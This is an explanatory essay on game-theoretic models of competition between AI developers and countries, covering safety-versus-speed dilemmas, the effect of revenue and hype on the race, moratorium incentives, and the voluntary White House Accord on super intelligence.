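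Each developer can work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is s times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions, but it risks a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever approach earns more. In a short race, two thresholds matter:

- Both developers do better if both are safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s.
- Safe development tends to win out when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s).

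If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where safety is best for both developers but unsafe work takes over. The table shows why, using a risk of 60%. Its figures count only the prize and are per round of a 100-round race.

| A developer's choice | If the rival is safe | If the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
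| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Two safe developers split the 100, getting 50 each. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and finishes in two-thirds of the time, which raises the prize to 150 a round, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so it expects 60. Two unsafe developers split that and expect 30 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer expects more from unsafe work whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both worked safely.

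At a risk of 70%, the unsafe payoffs fall to 45 and 22.5. A developer that is sure its rival will be safe now does best by being safe too. But being safe gains it only 5 if the rival is safe and loses it 22.5 if not, so a developer that is unsure will still choose to be unsafe. With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

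In the model, which counts only what developers earn, unsafe work is the better choice at risks below 33%. That result doesn't show whether the public would agree.

### Would anyone race if AI were vapour?

Even if today's AI earned nothing (b = 0), the dilemma in the short race would be the same, because neither threshold depends on b and the prize would still be worth 100 a round. This contradicts the inference some people make that nobody needs to race if today's AI is worthless. A smaller b also makes the prize outweigh present earnings in longer races. If b fell from 4 to 1, this would be true of any race of up to 10,000 rounds.

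The inference holds only if the prize is also illusory and developers know it, because they act on what they believe about the prize (B) and the number of rounds to the finish (W). If the finish is a million rounds away but they think it is 100, they will accept a 60% risk of a setback for a prize that is actually worth only 0.01 a round. Useless chatbots might make them doubt that the finish is near, but they could also see the chatbots as a poor early version of something much better.

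In a very long race b does matter, and a larger b can favour safety. If nobody detects unsafe work, developers who stay safe as long as their rival does tend to win out when the risk of a setback is above c/b, where c is the cost of precautions per round. If c is 1, that threshold is 25% when b is 4 and 12.5% when b is 8. A developer with a bigger market can more easily afford precautions and has more to lose from a setback. If b were only 2 and c still 1, two safe developers would spend all their earnings on precautions. Worthless products could therefore make safety worse in a long race.

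### Four ways present value could speed up the race

Real developers pursue customers and the prize at the same time, and success with customers can change how hard they pursue the prize.

**Revenue can reward speed.** Han and colleagues assume that developers share the market in proportion to their speed, so an unsafe developer that nobody catches gets 60% of b when competing with a safe one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms with no final prize. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high they keep to the pace of safety knowledge without any government forcing them. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what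 each firm expects the other to do.

The more profits depend on capability, the more risk the firms will accept. Suppose their profits would grow by 4% a year if both developed AI at full speed, and safety knowledge grows half as fast as capability could. Holding capability to the pace of safety knowledge would cost them 2 percentage points of profit growth a year, so it is worthwhile only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 2% a year. If full speed raised profits by 8% a year, the risk would have to be above 4%.

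There is good evidence that customers reward better models. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among Ramp's business customers, and OpenAI's revenue growth stalled after a poorly received release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. It is harder to show that this pressure leads developers to cut back on safety.

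Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a version of Han's race in pairs. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and when they were behind. The researchers found these patterns only after their main predictions had failed. They had expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected a player's general attitude to risk to matter. The effect of race position was significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Volunteers playing for small sums may also behave differently from a company's board.

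**Revenue also pays for research.** OpenAI and Anthropic spend much of what they earn on computing for new models. But OpenAI's revenue doesn't cover its costs, so it relies on investors for the rest. In September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

**Success today can raise expectations of future rewards.** Basu also describes Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a valuation depends on large future profits, but current revenue affects what investors expect, as the fall in CoreWeave's shares after the news about OpenAI's revenue showed. There is less evidence that revenue changes what developers believe. Amodei bases his forecasts on how fast models are improving,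 not on how much customers pay.

Clear evidence that today's AI was worthless could slow the race even if developers wanted to win as much as before, because they would have trouble raising the money to compete.

**If millions of people value chatbots, politicians may be afraid to slow AI down.** This route has the least support. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. People can enjoy the chatbot they have without wanting a more powerful one next year. Politicians do resist slowing AI, but they tend to cite national leadership and future growth rather than users' current gains.

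### Why firms might race for a prize worth less than nothing

How much a developer will risk also depends on how bad it would be to lose. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of this, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate. Each developer starts with some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which slows it down by that amount. The fastest developer wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that destroys all the value. "Enmity" measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster, from 0 (no loss at all) to 1 (just as bad). If developers know each other's capabilities:

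winner's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster is 25%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises it to 50%. A developer whose AI speeds up its research could therefore take more safety precautions, at least until its rivals catch up. Bova and colleagues propose that developers reduce enmity by promising to donate much of any enormous profit. If the winner gave half to causes that its rivals valued as highly as winning, enmity would halve.

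*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work at least as well as people. It assumes that being first would be enormously valuable but could also cause a catastrophe. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, every firm races even though winning has negative expected value.

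An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, whoever causes it. With few firms, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, so the expected value of winning is 80 − 40 = 40. With more firms, each cuts back on safety and the risk rises to 40%. The expected value of winning is now 60 − 80 = −20, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, the other firms still face the 40% risk of catastrophe, for an expected value of −80. A firm that expects its rivals to continue would therefore still rather win than let a rival win.

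Dziuda (2026) gives the same explanation in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. If catastrophe will hit firms whether or not they compete, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would also explain why executives keep building AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. A rule that slowed every firm could benefit all of them.

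In this model, more money per firm always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make it more dangerous. When there are few competitors, a richer firm may spend more on safety as well as speed. Revenue from chatbots could therefore speed up progress and also pay for more safety work.

The result depends on a very large reward for being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which rivals also deploy AGI at a loss, assumes that the second developer gets almost none of the market. Today's AI market isn't like that, since Anthropic and OpenAI both earn tens of billions of dollars and customers move between them. The market for AGI might be different, for instance if the leader's AI improved itself too fast for rivals to catch up. But if it stayed like today's, developers would have less reason to race for a prize with negative value.

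### How much of the speed comes from competition?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tried to measure how much competition adds. He modeled three developers progressing from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among research, safety and customers. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would destroy all three developers.

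The three developers go faster than they would under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. They do so because they are competing for the prize and because each considers only its own potential loss, even though its speed endangers all three.

| Scenario | Computing power for research | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
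| Contest, but each developer counts all the harm from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement under a common rule. If developers first start counting all the harm, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the shares are 69% and 20%, and their average is 44%. So on average, the contest accounts for most of the extra danger only when the assumed risk is high.

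The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest just high enough to make that their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not how strong the real contest is. If racing took less than about 13 months, or carried a risk below about 12%, no contest strength would produce the assumed behaviour.

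Gan deliberately leaves out revenue from customers, so his result can't show whether selling chatbots speeds up the race. Revenue could speed it up or slow it down. Under the common rule, almost 95% of computing power would go to customers, compared with 45% when developers race. If customers paid for that computing power, developers would have a reason to slow down. But they would also have reasons to go faster, because better models attract customers and developers can spend the revenue on more chips.

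The race is very sensitive to the size of the prize. Gan's main case assumes that the prize is half of the developers' total final value. If it were a quarter and nothing else changed, the developers would cut research from 50% of computing power to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49%.

One developer can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it kept to the common rule's pace, its two rivals would cut research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment, but in Gan's model rivals can speed up if the prize is small enough.

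### Does hype drive the race?

If beliefs about the size of the prize matter this much, exaggerating it could do harm. Han and colleagues say that rhetoric about how close AGI is might strongly influence the race, although they don't model it. Someone who thinks the prize is imaginary could conclude that the best way to stop the race is to expose the hype.

The best reply is that developers also have evidence that doesn't come from marketing, such as the recent mathematical proofs and the pace of their own research. An article about a failed chatbot project is unlikely to change their minds. Debunking could even backfire, because a government convinced that AI is all hype would see no reason to regulate it, while developers who disagreed kept racing.

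Criticism of hype can still reduce the incentive to race if it addresses claims about what the winner would gain. A developer might take fewer risks if it believed a rival's six-month lead would not be permanent. Evidence that customers switch easily between providers is more relevant to that belief than evidence that today's chatbots make mistakes.

### Do the benefits justify speed?

Others think AI is so valuable that slowing it down would be a mistake. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". If AI can bring forward treatments for disease, each year of delay means more deaths as well as lost income.

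But large benefits don't settle whether to race if going faster also raises the risk of disaster. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. Jones notes that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

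By the same method, a one-year delay that lowered the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10,000 per person. Today's AI tools produce a consumer surplus of $183 billion a year, or only around $540 per American, and delaying new models wouldn't take that away. But it would postpone the added benefits of better models, which might be far larger. Any estimate of those benefits has to include lives saved by faster medical research, since a treatment that lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would also be worth $10,000 per person.

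In Gan's model, delay lowers the risk because safety research continues in the meantime. If that research made no progress, going slower would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer. People who favor delay therefore need evidence that another year would make the next system safer, while those who favor speed need evidence that it would not, or that the benefits of moving sooner outweigh the gain in safety.

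### Can people use today's AI while more capable systems wait?

People could keep using present AI systems during a pause on more capable ones, and Narayanan thinks firms have barely begun to use the present systems' potential. Gan's common rule would leave more computing power for customers, so they might get faster or cheaper service from the same models.

A pause would still have drawbacks. It could delay the first model to meet Epoch's standard for an employee, which none has met so far. OpenAI's investors are paying partly for future systems, so without those it might have to raise prices, although it would also save money on training. A pause also wouldn't remove the danger from systems already in use. Criminals would still have today's AI, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that have advanced beyond safety knowledge remain dangerous until that knowledge catches up.

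The hardest objection to waiting is that no developer can safely do it alone. Waiting works much better if rivals, including those in other countries, also wait.

### Could self-interest favour a moratorium?

Many people think countries would never agree to wait, because each would do better by racing whatever the others did. Thousands of people have called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded that a US moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to build superintelligence.

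*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes this. A country wins nothing if it loses control of its own superintelligence, so it should hold back if it believes its rival will. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both racing and restraint are stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

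In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when a moratorium would serve each country's own interests. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. The most important variable is how bad losing control would be relative to the value of winning safely.

In a simplified version, two equal countries each have half a chance of winning safely if both pause. A safe win is worth 1, so each expects 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses is sure to win, but has a 15% chance of losing control. If losing control is as bad as a safe win is good, the racing country expects 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, so it breaks the agreement. If losing control is three times as bad, it expects 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.4, so it keeps to the pause. Racing and pausing are equally attractive when losing control is about 2.3 times as bad as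 a safe win is good.

AI's value could also undermine a moratorium. Leaders might hold back because a loss of control seems three times as large as the gain from a safe win. If they came to think a safe win was worth twice as much, the loss would seem only one and a half times as large as the gain, and they would race. Roussel and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on perceptions. They argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the two governments' leaders make this decision, and they don't have to share the public's view. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban.

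A moratorium could fail even with enough fear. Roussel and colleagues find cases in which the leading country pauses but the trailing country races because it sees its only chance to overtake. Each side would also need to know what the other was building. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

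Racing therefore isn't always the rational choice, though that doesn't mean a moratorium is achievable. Some developers have at least said they want to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of the most capable AI, and the heads of several rival companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits.

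### The White House Accord

That same month, the US government and the industry agreed on something much weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

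Each company agreed to four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the controls work. An independent outsider audits or evaluates them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

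The accord doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI, how much computing power it uses or how capable its models become. It sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. It says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. No Chinese company signed it. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

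Audits could still make AI safer by finding dangerous behaviour before release. But Gan calculates that safety work alone would achieve much less than a limit on speed. If every developer raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, partly because developers would respond by racing faster. With the same spending on safety and a common rule on research, the probability would be about 4%.

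Han's model suggests that a stronger agreement would have to put the prize for winning the race at risk. A developer caught working unsafely loses only its earnings for that round, which are at most 4 in a race where the prize is worth 100 a round. Better detection therefore makes little difference in a short race. Detection would matter far more if an auditor's finding could stop a company from training or releasing its next model, because the company could then lose the prize.
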